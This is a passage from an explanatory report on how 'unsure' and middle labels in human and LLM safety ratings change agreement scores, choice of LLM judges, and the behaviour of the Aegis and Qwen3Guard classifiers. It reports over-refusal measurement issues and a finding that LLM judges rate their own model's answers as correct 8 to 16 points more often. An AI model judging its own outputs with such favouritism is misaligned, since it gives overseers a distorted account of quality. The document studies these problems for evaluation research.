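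Dropping an "unsure" answer is even worse when the rater gave it because she lacked cultural context. The 2025 paper simulated small panels by drawing five ratings at a time from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that the other panels usually passed as safe. A rater who says she lacks the context may be looking at one of these images. If the developer ignores her answer, the remaining votes come from people who either had the context or didn't notice they needed it. It would be better to send the image to someone from the relevant culture.

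On the question about other people, a rater may answer "unsure" because she doesn't know whether an image would offend a stranger, even if she is certain that it doesn't offend her. Raters are asked for a reason only after the question about their own view, so an analyst can't separate this uncertainty from the other kinds.

Raters could also skip an image. The screen showed the prompt first and hid the image until the rater chose to see it, so a skip could mean the rater expected something upsetting. If so, leaving out the missing ratings makes the whole set look milder. The study was designed to show each person 55 images, including five tests, and the researchers classed anyone with fewer than 45 ratings as low quality, so a rater who skipped eleven images could be excluded from the main analysis.

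The five tests were plainly harmless images, such as a photo of an Irish dog, which raters should have marked "Not at all harmful". Reviewers looked at the individual answers of any rater who seemed suspicious, for example for finishing in under 20 minutes or choosing "Not harmful" more than 35 times. They could accept "Unsure" on a test image as a reasonable mistake. Reviewing answers individually avoids automatically penalising honest doubt, but it takes much more work than a fixed pass mark.

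### Three treatments in one project

Five experts trained in safety policy had already labeled each DIVE image "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". During the project, Rastogi and colleagues treated these experts' "unsure" answers in three ways.

They wanted images that divided opinion, so they prioritized those with two or three "unsafe" votes out of five. In this selection, "unsure" counted as "safe", so an image with two "unsafe" and three "unsure" votes had the same priority as one with two "unsafe" and three "safe" votes.

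To compare experts with ordinary raters, the researchers then gave each image the label that most experts had chosen. They left out five images for which that label was "unsure". For another seven, "safe" and "unsafe" were tied, and the researchers labelled these "unsafe". With five votes per image, such a tie could happen only if one expert answered "unsure", so that answer had the same effect as a vote for "unsafe".

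Each decision is defensible. Only 12 of the 1,000 images needed either of the last two rules, so those rules could change the share of unsafe images by at most 1.2 percentage points. In a project with more doubtful cases, the same mix of rules could have a large effect that readers couldn't trace.

Ordinary raters' "Unsure" answers are hard to average because they have no place on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose two groups both average 1.0 when they give a number, but one answers "Unsure" 5% of the time and the other 15%. An analyst who codes "Unsure" as 2, the middle of the scale, gets averages of 1.05 and 1.15. That gap comes only from how often each group answers "Unsure", yet it is almost half the 0.23 difference between women's average rating of the harm to themselves (1.08) and men's (0.85). Leaving out the "Unsure" answers avoids this problem, but it assumes that the images people were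 unsure about were no more harmful to them than the rest.

### A label check in eleven languages

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) let reviewers answer "Unsure" or "Skip" and reported the two separately. They used language models to produce over a million harmful and harmless requests in dozens of languages, for training chatbots and testing what they refuse. They then asked people with professional experience in areas such as AI safety or content moderation to check samples in languages they spoke fluently. The reviewers were unpaid, so they had no reason to fear that answering "Unsure" would cost them money.

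Each form contained 20 requests labelled "harmful" and 20 labelled "benign", and respondents judged whether each label was right. The instructions were to choose "Unsure" if they could not determine the label and "Skip" if they preferred not to assess the request. Fifteen people returned a form, which gave 600 judgements in 11 languages.

| Label to check | Correct | Incorrect | Unsure | Skip | Correct, % of all | Correct, % without skips | Correct, % without skips or "Unsure" |
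|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 273 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.1 |
| Benign | 196 | 57 | 37 | 10 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 77.5 |
| Both | 469 | 68 | 45 | 18 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 87.3 |

Neuwinger and colleagues report percentages of all judgements, which are the lowest of the three. Dropping both kinds of non-answer would have raised the overall figure of 78.2% by nine points and the figure for "benign" labels by twelve. Both versions are valid, since the lower one gives the share of labels that respondents confirmed and the higher one gives the share they confirmed when they reached a verdict. Respondents called only 11.3% of the labels incorrect, so the 78.2% figure does not mean that the other 21.8% are mistaken.

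Respondents were unsure about 12.3% of the "benign" labels and 2.7% of the "harmful" ones. The researchers made the benign requests by keeping the wording of harmful ones but replacing the dangerous details with innocent ones, so the results are often borderline. Some respondents felt that a fictional or softened version still had a harmful purpose. Under the instructions, a request was harmful if it sought content or help that would facilitate, encourage or constitute harm, and claims such as "fictional" or "for research" did not settle the label by themselves. Respondents may have been unsure because they lacked context about the user or because they had trouble applying this definition to borderline requests, and the single "Unsure" option doesn't distinguish these reasons.

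These doubts affect any test of over-refusal that uses the same requests. Respondents judged 19% of the supposedly benign requests harmful, or 31% if "Unsure" also counts as harmful. When a chatbot declines such a request, its refusal may match the respondents' judgment. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that their over-refusal figures may be too high for this reason.

Of the 18 answers in the "Skip" column, 17 came from the only French respondent, who skipped the label question on the last 17 requests. It looks like this person stopped answering rather than skipping those requests because they were distasteful. For French, the share of labels marked correct is 35% of all 40 requests, 61% without the skips, and 78% without the skips or the five "Unsure" answers. Dropping these skips from the calculation seems the better choice, since stopping early is little evidence about whether the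 remaining labels are correct.

"Unsure" answers were also unevenly spread across respondents. The Greek respondent chose "Unsure" for 10 of 40 requests, while the two English respondents together chose it for 1 of 80. Among the requests that people assessed, Greek and French had the highest rates of "Unsure" and the lowest scores for natural wording. Clumsy text may have made the requests harder to judge. But each of these languages had only one respondent, so it is just as possible that those two people were critical of everything. The paper treats the pooled percentages as descriptions of these 15 forms, not as estimates for the whole dataset.

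Respondents also saw the existing label before they judged it, unlike the raters in DICES and DIVE. People in doubt may accept a label that is already there. If so, the form produced fewer "Unsure" answers and more "Correct" ones than if respondents had labelled the requests from scratch.

### How coding changes agreement

Developers often report how well raters agree as a sign that their labels are reliable. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on a share *p* of the items and would agree on a share *c* by chance, given how often each uses each answer, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

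Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies, with these results:

| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: unsafe | Second rater: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: safe | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| First rater: unsafe | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| First rater: unsure | 4 | 3 | 2 |

An analyst can get five different values of kappa from this table.

| Treatment of "unsure" | Agreement, % | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A third answer | 78 | 0.54 |
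| Same as safe | 86 | 0.60 |
| Halfway between safe and unsafe | 85 | 0.62 |
| Same as unsafe | 84 | 0.63 |
| Replies with any "unsure" dropped | 90 | 0.74 |

In the halfway version, a disagreement between "unsure" and a definite answer counts half as much as one between "safe" and "unsafe". Dropping replies gives by far the highest figure because it removes the 16 that at least one rater found difficult. The remaining 84 are easier, so the raters agree more about them. A developer who reports 0.74 without mentioning the 16 dropped replies makes the policy look clearer than it is.

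When "unsure" is treated as a third answer, two raters who both choose it count as agreeing, although they share only an inability to decide. *GRASP* uses this coding for DICES, with the same rule for combining the sixteen questions. It compares the agreement within a demographic group with the agreement between that group and everyone else. If members of one group choose "unsure" more readily, their agreement with outsiders can fall even when both sides would call the same conversations unsafe. An analyst should repeat the calculation without the "unsure" labels before interpreting such a result as a difference in values.

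*IndicSafe* (2026) is a real example of the halfway approach, although its "ambiguous" label is a middle category, not a record of the rater's own doubt. Eighteen bilingual raters checked GPT-4o's safety labels for 3,000 model outputs in English and South Asian languages. Kappa between the model and the raters was 0.64 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted for less. *IndicSafe* interprets the increase as a sign that many of the disagreements were about borderline cases. That may be true, but the gain of 0.03 is small compared with the remaining gap of 0.33 to perfect agreement.

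To calculate a correlation, an analyst has to give "unsure" a numerical value or leave it out. Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of the DICES conversations had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. The value given to "unsure" should have little effect on an average over 112 people when only about 6% of labels are "unsure". It could have a much larger effect on the correlation for one person who often pressed "Unsure", because her answers are not averaged with other people's. The choice could therefore change the 0.51 figure for human raters more than it changes the average rating used in both correlations.

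When nearly all answers are the same, a single "Unsure" can determine the result. In Neuwinger and colleagues' check, one English respondent marked all 40 labels "Correct", and the other marked 39 "Correct" and one "Unsure". They agreed on 97.5% of the labels, but kappa was exactly 0 because chance alone would produce that much agreement, given how often each respondent chose each answer. Dropping the request marked "Unsure" makes agreement perfect but leaves kappa undefined, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The two German respondents produced the same result.

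Kappa was also 0 for the two Ukrainian respondents, who agreed on only 27 of 40 labels. Together with the answer totals, this means that one marked all 40 labels "Correct", while the other disputed 12 and was unsure about one. Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who gave the same answer throughout, whereas Neuwinger and colleagues excluded nobody. But because the form supplies the labels, 40 answers of "Correct" could come from someone who read every request and agreed or from someone who read none.

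## Language models as raters

People can't read every reply that a popular chatbot gives, so developers use LLM judges for much of the rating. Before relying on a judge, a developer tests it on a sample of replies that people have also rated. Several people label each reply, and the developer keeps the majority label. The judge's score, which researchers call the hit rate, is the share of replies where its label matches the majority label.

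The test works well when people agree. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether AI agents hold back when they should, used an LLM judge to decide whether an agent had abstained in each of 200 responses. Three human annotators were unanimous on 91.5% of the responses. The judge differed from their majority on four, each time labeling the response an abstention when most annotators had not. The researchers had given the judge a separate definition of abstaining for each kind of scenario. They had also revised its instructions after it missed cases where an agent blocked a problematic step but finished the safe ones.

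People agreed much less in *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give up a position under attack. Two people labelled the same 30 responses, and their kappa was 0.395 for the choice between "held" and "gave in". The judge's kappa with each of them was between 0.405 and 0.469, so it matched people about as well as they matched each other, although with 30 responses these figures have margins of error of roughly 0.3. Agreement was weaker with a third label for partly giving in, and most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. *Beyond Social Pressure* attributes the disagreement more to ambiguous labels than to the judge. That is plausible, but if the labels are ambiguous, a mismatch with the human label does not show that the judge is wrong.

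*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements and criticises the usual hit rate because it ignores agreement by chance. If 2% of replies are unsafe, a judge that labels everything "safe" has a hit rate of 98% but a kappa of 0, because kappa corrects for chance. However, kappa doesn't help when people find both labels defensible for a reply.

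### Matching clicks or matching judgements

People and language-model judges that rate both answers as defensible may still favor different ones when they have to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues construct an example with one item, a group of people and two judges. Each judge's percentages are shares of repeated runs on that item.

| | Accepts only "toxic", % | Accepts only "not toxic", % | Accepts both, % | Clicks "toxic" if forced, % | Accepts "toxic", % |
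|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Judge A | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Judge B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

In this example, people who are torn between the two labels always click "not toxic", while both judges click "toxic" when torn. Judge A's clicks match the people's exactly, so it scores better when clicks are compared. Judge B finds the same answers reasonable as the people do and differs from them only in what it clicks when torn. A moderation team that removes any comment at least half of people would accept as toxic should prefer judge B, because judge A would leave this comment up.

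The first version of the paper tests 50 artificial judges on simulated data. When the simulated people and judges leaned in opposite directions, the hit rate and similar measures did not reliably show which judge would do well at filtering or estimating prevalence. A developer can't detect opposite leanings from forced-choice labels alone. Careless mistakes by the human raters usually did less damage to the choice of judge.

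The simulations also support offering a well-defined "maybe". When the form had an option for every set of answers a rater might find reasonable, one rating per item was as good for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form without those options. That would cut the cost of human labels by two-thirds. But the simulated raters always used the extra options as intended, and real raters may not.

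### Eleven tasks and nine judges

In the published version, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models on eleven existing rating tasks. Only one task, labelling the toxicity of online comments from Civil Comments, is close to safety rating. In three others, which have 100 human ratings per item, raters decide how two statements are related, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Four concern the quality of summaries, with eight ratings per item. The remaining three, with three ratings per item, cover factual accuracy and two properties of chatbot conversations.

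The researchers sampled 200 items from each task and gave every judge two prompts, one to pick the best answer and one to select all answers that could reasonably apply. Any reply other than letters counted as invalid and lowered the judge's score, so a judge that wrote "it depends" did worse than one that guessed. In the forced-choice prompt for SNLI, one of the tasks about pairs of statements, the researchers also told the judge that low accuracy might get it disqualified and that it should choose the best category if it felt uncertain. Such pressure may push paid workers away from honest answers, though nobody knows whether a language model reacts the same way.

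They then compared several ways of scoring a judge against people:

| What the measure compares | Examples |
|---|---|
| The judge's usual label with the human majority label | Hit rate, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| How the judge's clicks and people's clicks divide among the options | Kullback–Leibler divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| The judge's usual label with all the answers that enough people accept | Coverage |
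| How often the judge and people accept each option | Mean squared error on response sets |

For each measure, the researchers picked the judge with the best score and tested it on filtering and estimating prevalence. In filtering, the judge should remove the same items people would. In estimating prevalence, it should find the same share of toxic or otherwise positive items as people do. Judges chosen by standard forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse on these tasks than judges chosen with response sets.

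The 31% is the largest loss, so it doesn't describe a typical task. It is also probably a relative figure. The paper's first version, which tested five judges on Civil Comments alone, gave 34%. In that test, the judge with the best hit rate made the same filtering decision as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best available judge. The gap is 29 percentage points, or about 34% of 84.

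The human data in these results are partly simulated. The human forced-choice ratings and the judges' answers to both prompts are real, but the raters had picked only one answer per item, so the researchers had to reconstruct their response sets, meaning all the answers each rater found reasonable. They assumed that a fraction β of the people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis with different values of β. The experiments therefore show how much the choice of judge could matter for a given β, but they don't measure β itself.

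A developer could find out by collecting both kinds of rating from the same people. The researchers estimate that 200 such pairs are enough for their method to work well in their setting. But these pairs also came from the reconstructed data, so the estimate provides little evidence about how consistently real raters would answer the two questions.

### "Hard to say" in Civil Comments

People who rated Civil Comments could answer "hard to say", but in the data that Guerdan and colleagues used, those answers are grouped with "not toxic". Anyone who treats a comment as toxic only when half of its raters called it toxic therefore counts "hard to say" as not toxic, perhaps without knowing it.

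Suppose 30% of raters called a comment toxic and the other 70% are in the merged category. If β is 0, the comment stays at 30% and counts as not toxic. If β is 0.3, another 21% of raters would have accepted "toxic", which brings the total to 51%, so the comment counts as toxic. A comment that starts at 40% reaches 50% at a β of about 0.17, and one that starts at 20% reaches it at 0.375.

The first version of the paper gives results for the two judges that show the effect most clearly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small. Each percentage is the share of comments on which the judge's ratings and the reconstructed human ratings lead to the same filtering decision.

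| β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, % | Mistral Small, % | Extra comments that count as toxic, compared with β = 0, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 66 | 26 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 52 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 84 | 78 |
| 0.4 | 42 | 100 | 94 |

The last column follows from Mistral Small's results. The model's answers don't depend on β, and raising β can only change people's decisions from not toxic to toxic. The model's decisions match people's on only 6% of comments at a β of 0 but on every comment at 0.4, so people's decisions on the other 94% must have changed from not toxic to toxic in between. According to the paper, even a β of 0.05 doubles the prevalence of toxicity.

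These swings would be much smaller in an ordinary batch of comments. The researchers deliberately chose comments that had divided the raters, and many of these were just below the 50% line, while most online comments are far from that line.

Mistral Small's lenient use of "toxic" also explains the reversal between the two judges. To match people on every comment at 0.4, it must have accepted "toxic" for at least 94% of the sample, and a program that labelled every comment toxic would have done about as well. This leniency fits people's labels if they hide many second opinions, but the result doesn't show that Mistral Small understood the disputed comments better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

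Forced-choice measures can't reflect this change, because β has no effect on what people clicked. Selecting a model by hit rate gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every value of β, which was the right choice up to 0.2 but not from 0.3. Selecting by Cohen's kappa gave Mistral Large, which matched people on 27% of decisions at a β of 0, so correcting for chance made the choice worse at that value.

Response sets did not always help either. At a β of 0, selecting a judge by mean squared error on response sets meant choosing Mistral Small, with its 6%, over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 61%. A judge can be close to people on average and still fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. If 35% of people accept "toxic", a judge that accepts it in 55% of runs is closer to them than one that accepts it in 5%, but it removes a comment that people would keep. A developer who wants a judge for filtering should therefore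 compare filtering decisions directly, at the cut-off they plan to use.

The value of β among people is unknown. The five judges' values ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.44 for Mistral Small. Guerdan and his co-authors argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two judges closest to human raters, Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were both above it. This argument is partly circular, because how close Mistral Small is to human raters depends on β. The judges also had no "hard to say" option, so their values describe the judgments underlying a plain "not toxic" answer.

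The "hard to say" answers alone probably could not produce a β of 0.3. Suppose 6% of all raters chose "hard to say", the same as the share of "unsure" labels in DICES, and all of them would have accepted "toxic". For a comment with 70% of its ratings in the merged category, β would be about 0.09. To reach 0.3, another 15% of all raters would have to accept "toxic" after clicking "not toxic" without indicating doubt. Publishing the "hard to say" answers separately would still have helped, since a β of 0.09 is enough to move a comment from 46% to just over 50%.

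### Do judges abstain?

Guerdan and colleagues gave their judges no way to decline, but *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) let raters abstain. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked answers as "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and were to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently. The answers came from five language models, which each answered 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. Every rater also saw the flashcard's own answer.

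The table shows how often the physicians and five of the judges abstained, and how well their remaining labels agreed with the physicians' majority on 200 questions that all ten physicians rated.

| Rater | Abstained on easiest questions, % | Abstained on hardest questions, % | Agreement on the rest, % | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.7 | 13.7 | 88.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 87.8 | 0.69 |
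| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0 | 84.5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1 | 1.4 | 82.0 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9 | 3.6 | 78.8 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3 | 7.5 | 69.2 | 0.33 |

(The physicians' abstention rates are medians, and their agreement is the average between each physician and the majority of the other nine.)

Physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on no more than about 0.5% of answers overall, and two never did in 19,000 answers. The two smallest models abstained most, but difficulty had little effect on how often they did so, and Qwen3-4B abstained less on hard questions than on easy ones. These two models also agreed least with the physicians on the answers they did label, so abstaining more often did not indicate that a judge's other labels were reliable.

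Part of the difference may be reasonable. Most of the physicians worked in neurology departments, and a neurologist has good reason to abstain on a question about childbirth, whereas a language model's training data covers every specialty. Gemini 3 Flash labelled every answer, including those on which physicians abstained, and still came close to their level of agreement. But it disagreed with the physicians' majority on about one answer in eight, and because it never abstained, the option did not help identify those answers.

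The setup may also have discouraged abstaining. Philipp and colleagues told each judge that it was an expert medical evaluator, which fits poorly with declining for lack of expertise. They also used the lowest available reasoning settings, which give a model little chance to detect a difficulty before it answers. A larger model with a higher reasoning setting might abstain more sensibly.

The study doesn't settle whether the judges tended to abstain on answers that physicians disagreed about. Philipp and colleagues compared abstentions with how difficult physicians found each question, but physicians often disagreed about difficulty. It would be more direct to compare abstentions with physicians' disagreements about the answers themselves. Outside the 200 shared questions, the first two physicians reached no majority on 15% of answers. If the strongest judges had used "abstain" for disputed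 answers, they would have used it far more than they did. It's also unclear whether abstaining prevented mistakes by the judges that used it, because no judge rated the same answers without the option.

In safety rating, the same behaviour would make a prevalence figure look more certain than it is. If a judge never answers "unsure", the figure is the same whether "unsure" counts as safe, unsafe or half unsafe, and the worst-case bounds shrink to a single point. The batch still contains doubtful replies, but the judge has labelled them "safe" or "unsafe". Defining "abstain" as lacking expertise would also miss the doubt of a vet who has the expertise but finds both answers defensible.

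Letting language models abstain did not prevent them from favouring their own answers. Five judges rated answers from their own model, and four of them marked those answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. A developer that uses its chatbot to judge the chatbot's own replies can't count on an "unsure" option to correct for this.

### Doubt hidden in binary labels

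If judges rarely report doubt, a developer can look for it by asking the same question more than once. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that LLM judges gave inconsistent scores across repeated runs, and in the worst case nearly arbitrary ones. If a judge labels a reply "unsafe" in 60% of runs, two runs will agree only 52% of the time, but a dataset built from one run records only "safe" or "unsafe". Running the judge ten times would reveal the split but not the reason for it, and a judge that gives the same wrong label all ten times would still look certain.

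In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. The responses came from the part of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, that covers drugs, weapons and banned substances. Any two models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the responses, even when both models came from the same family. When two models' labels conflict on 20% of responses, their estimates of the share of unsafe responses can differ by up to 20 percentage points, or match if the disagreements cancel out.

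Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if other people relabelled the BeaverTails dataset. They reason that people disagree about safety more than language models do, as earlier studies found. The estimate is rough because it applies results from one group of topics to the whole dataset, and because three of the five models were small, with at most eight billion parameters. Stronger models might agree more often.

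Some of this disagreement arises because BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, a second dataset that the five models labelled, supply "safe" and "unsafe" labels without detailed guidelines, so each model has to decide borderline cases by itself. For each of these five judges, the researchers trained a small, readable model to predict the judge's labels from the presence of 483 concepts, such as ammunition. Given one response that the judge had labelled unsafe and one that it had labelled safe, the small model scored the unsafe one higher 78% to 88% of the time on BeaverTails and 80% to 83% on WildGuardMix. The judges' labels therefore follow fairly regular patterns and can't be mostly random. Labels on the disputed responses could still be close to random, though, since these results may come from easy cases.

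Raters can disagree in consistent ways without being unsure. When the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the small models correctly identified the difference from the labels alone. The instructions gave neither copy a reason to answer "unsure". The same method found similar differences among the human raters of DICES. Some had apparently marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected to replies that changed the subject instead of refusing. People who apply the wrong rule, or their own rule, may never think of pressing "unsure", and only a comparison with other raters will identify them.

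A developer can therefore treat disagreement between two judges as an "unsure" and send the response to a specialist. Two judges like those on BeaverTails would flag 10% to 20% of responses this way, many more than the physicians' judges flagged by abstaining. They would still miss responses on which both make the same mistake, which is more likely if the judges come from the same developer and learned from similar data.

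Taking a vote among the judges discards these flags and may do little to improve agreement with human raters. Philipp and colleagues searched for the best panel of up to seven judges. The five-model panel they selected had a kappa of 0.695 with the physicians, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. When abstentions left a panel tied, they counted the answer as "incorrect". A safety team that copied this rule would label tied replies "unsafe", and a model trained on the panel's labels would learn from them as if the judges had agreed.

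## Safety classifiers trained with a middle label

The simplest way to measure how a recode rule affects a safety classifier is to train the same classifier twice on the same data, counting the doubtful labels once as safe and once as unsafe. NVIDIA did this in 2024.

### One dataset, two filters

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes about 26,000 prompts and conversations that twelve raters labelled as "Safe", "Needs Caution" or one of the harm categories. "Needs Caution" accounts for 3,461 of the 26,133 labels in the published breakdown, or 13%. NVIDIA added it so that ambiguous requests would not automatically count as unsafe. Each developer could decide whether to block them.

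The "Needs Caution" label has at least three meanings. The taxonomy reserves it for cases without enough context to judge. The raters' instructions also tell them to use it if they are "not sure whether it is toxic or not", which is about the rater's own uncertainty. The policy text for the classifier mentions content that is unethical or goes against social norms in general. A rater could therefore choose the label for the reply about sedating a dog because she can't see who is asking, doesn't know the drug, or disapproves of drugging a dog to keep it quiet.

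Ghosh and colleagues built the two classifiers by further training Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 11,000 of the examples. They counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe when training the "defensive" version and as safe when training the "permissive" version.

They compared the versions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags). On a scale of 0 to 100, a classifier scores 100 only if it flags every unsafe text and nothing else. On NVIDIA's own test set, the defensive version scored 85 and the permissive one 76. The permissive version did better on two outside datasets, scoring 77 against 68 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI and 68 against 64 on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts.

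The result on NVIDIA's own test set partly follows from how the test counts doubtful cases. The set contains 639 unsafe texts, 412 safe ones and 148 labelled "Needs Caution". According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations always count the 148 as unsafe. A permissive classifier treats them as safe, so one that applied this rule perfectly would miss all 148 and score 90. A program that flagged every text would score 79, more than the real permissive classifier did. If the test counted the 148 as safe, a defensive classifier that perfectly applied its rule of treating them as unsafe would score 90 instead.

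F1 also doesn't show how often each version blocks harmless requests. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduces a rival classifier, comes closer to giving error rates. It tested each classifier as a filter for a chatbot called Tulu 2, replacing the chatbot's answer with a refusal whenever the filter detected harm. The researchers sent the chatbot 2,000 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, all written in the style of attacks.

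| Filter | Harmful requests answered, % | Harmless requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| Aegis permissive | 32.7 | 3.6 |
| Aegis defensive | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| WildGuard | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The defensive filter stopped 406 more harmful requests than the permissive one and blocked 31 more harmless ones. Everyday requests would probably cause fewer false alarms than these imitation attacks did. The WildGuard filter made far fewer mistakes of both kinds than either Aegis version, so better training can achieve much more than a different recode rule.

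*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested both versions on material from areas such as finance, law and education. The defensive version again caught more unsafe texts, with higher recall in all twelve categories and an average of 66%, against 44% for the permissive version. In law, the weakest category for both, the defensive version missed 64% of the unsafe texts and the permissive version missed 84%. Counting doubtful labels as unsafe did not make up for a lack of relevant training data.

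### Much the same ranking, a different cutoff

A classifier of this kind can score each text and flag those that score above a cutoff. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all possible cutoffs. This area depends on how well the classifier ranks texts by how unsafe they are, not on the cutoff chosen.

On NVIDIA's test set, this area was 0.941 for both versions, and on the two outside collections the versions differed by no more than 0.004. Recoding the doubtful labels seems to have had little effect on the ranking, and mainly to have changed how readily the classifier flags a text. The original Llama Guard's performance on NVIDIA's test set is consistent with this, since its area was 0.930, nearly as high as the new versions', but its F1 was only 62.

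A developer might have got almost the same two filters from one classifier with two cutoffs. The developer would still need doubtful examples to choose the cutoffs sensibly, so the middle label would be useful even if it were left out of the training data.

NVIDIA's next dataset keeps the "Needs Caution" label but recodes it in only one way. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, explain that the label helps raters who are unsure, and that a gaming assistant might tolerate more dark humour than a product for business users. They count it as safe in all their experiments and leave a defensive version for future work. This choice also affects the labels for chatbot replies. Raters judged whole conversations, and only those they found unsafe went to a jury of three language models, which decided whether the reply itself was harmful. If "Needs Caution" counts as safe, replies in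 conversations with that label are marked safe without the jury reviewing them.

The label's status is still confusing in later products. The sample prompt for NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* lists "Needs Caution" as the thirteenth of its "unsafe content categories". For an earlier classifier trained on the same family of data, NVIDIA lists the label separately from the safe category and the 23 unsafe ones. Anyone who installs one of these classifiers should test it on doubtful texts rather than rely on the category's name.

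### Building a class from models that disagree

Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, labels each prompt or reply as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines content as controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

The team had more than 1.19 million training examples, some labelled by people and many by votes among earlier Qwen models, but few of them were controversial. It had also noticed that a classifier becomes more lenient if its training data contains a larger proportion of safe examples. When the team doubled that proportion, the classifier changed some borderline texts from "unsafe" to "safe". The team used this effect to find controversial examples:

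1. It split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. It trained two classifiers on half A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one was lenient and the other strict.
3. Both classifiers labelled half B. Where they agreed, the text received their shared label, and where they disagreed, it became "controversial".
4. The team repeated the process in the other direction, training on B and labelling A.
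5. It split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct mistakes in the labels.

(In its description of step 2, the technical report calls the classifier with extra safe examples the strict one. This contradicts the team's own earlier finding and is probably a slip.)

A classifier can memorise the labels of its training examples, including the wrong ones. If the two classifiers labelled the half they were trained on instead of the other half, they would agree too often.

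"Controversial" in this data therefore means that a text falls between a lenient cutoff and a strict one. The team set the distance between the cutoffs when it chose the proportions in step 2. A text can get this label even if no person was in doubt about it. Two classifiers may disagree about a drug dose because they were trained on few examples of dosing advice, even if any vet would find the answer obvious. They may also agree on a text that divides people, perhaps because nearly all similar training examples had the same label.

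### Strict and loose modes

A developer can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. A children's app and a crime writer's assistant can therefore use the same classifier without retraining it.

The table compares F1 scores for the largest Qwen3Guard model (8 billion parameters) with the scores that *WildGuard* reports for the two Aegis classifiers.

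| Test | Aegis defensive | Aegis permissive | Qwen3Guard strict | Qwen3Guard loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 70.0 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation dataset, prompts | 67.5 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis, prompts | 84.8 | 82.9 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 100 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 77.7 | 70.5 | 100 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 78.5 | 71.5 | 88.9 | 85.6 |
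| HarmBench, replies | 62.2 | 60.8 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| SafeRLHF, replies | 59.3 | 55.9 | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails, replies | 74.7 | 73.8 | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| XSTest, replies | 52.8 | 60.4 | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| WildGuardTest, replies | 49.1 | 56.4 | 78.9 | 77.3 |

On ten of the eleven tests, the same treatment of doubtful texts, strict or lenient, gives both companies' classifiers their higher score. Scores are higher with strict treatment on Aegis, for example, and with lenient treatment on ToxicChat. The classifiers have different training data and different definitions of the middle label, so the most likely explanation is that the tests have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. A high score with strict treatment on the Aegis test mainly shows that strict treatment matches NVIDIA's policy for that test.

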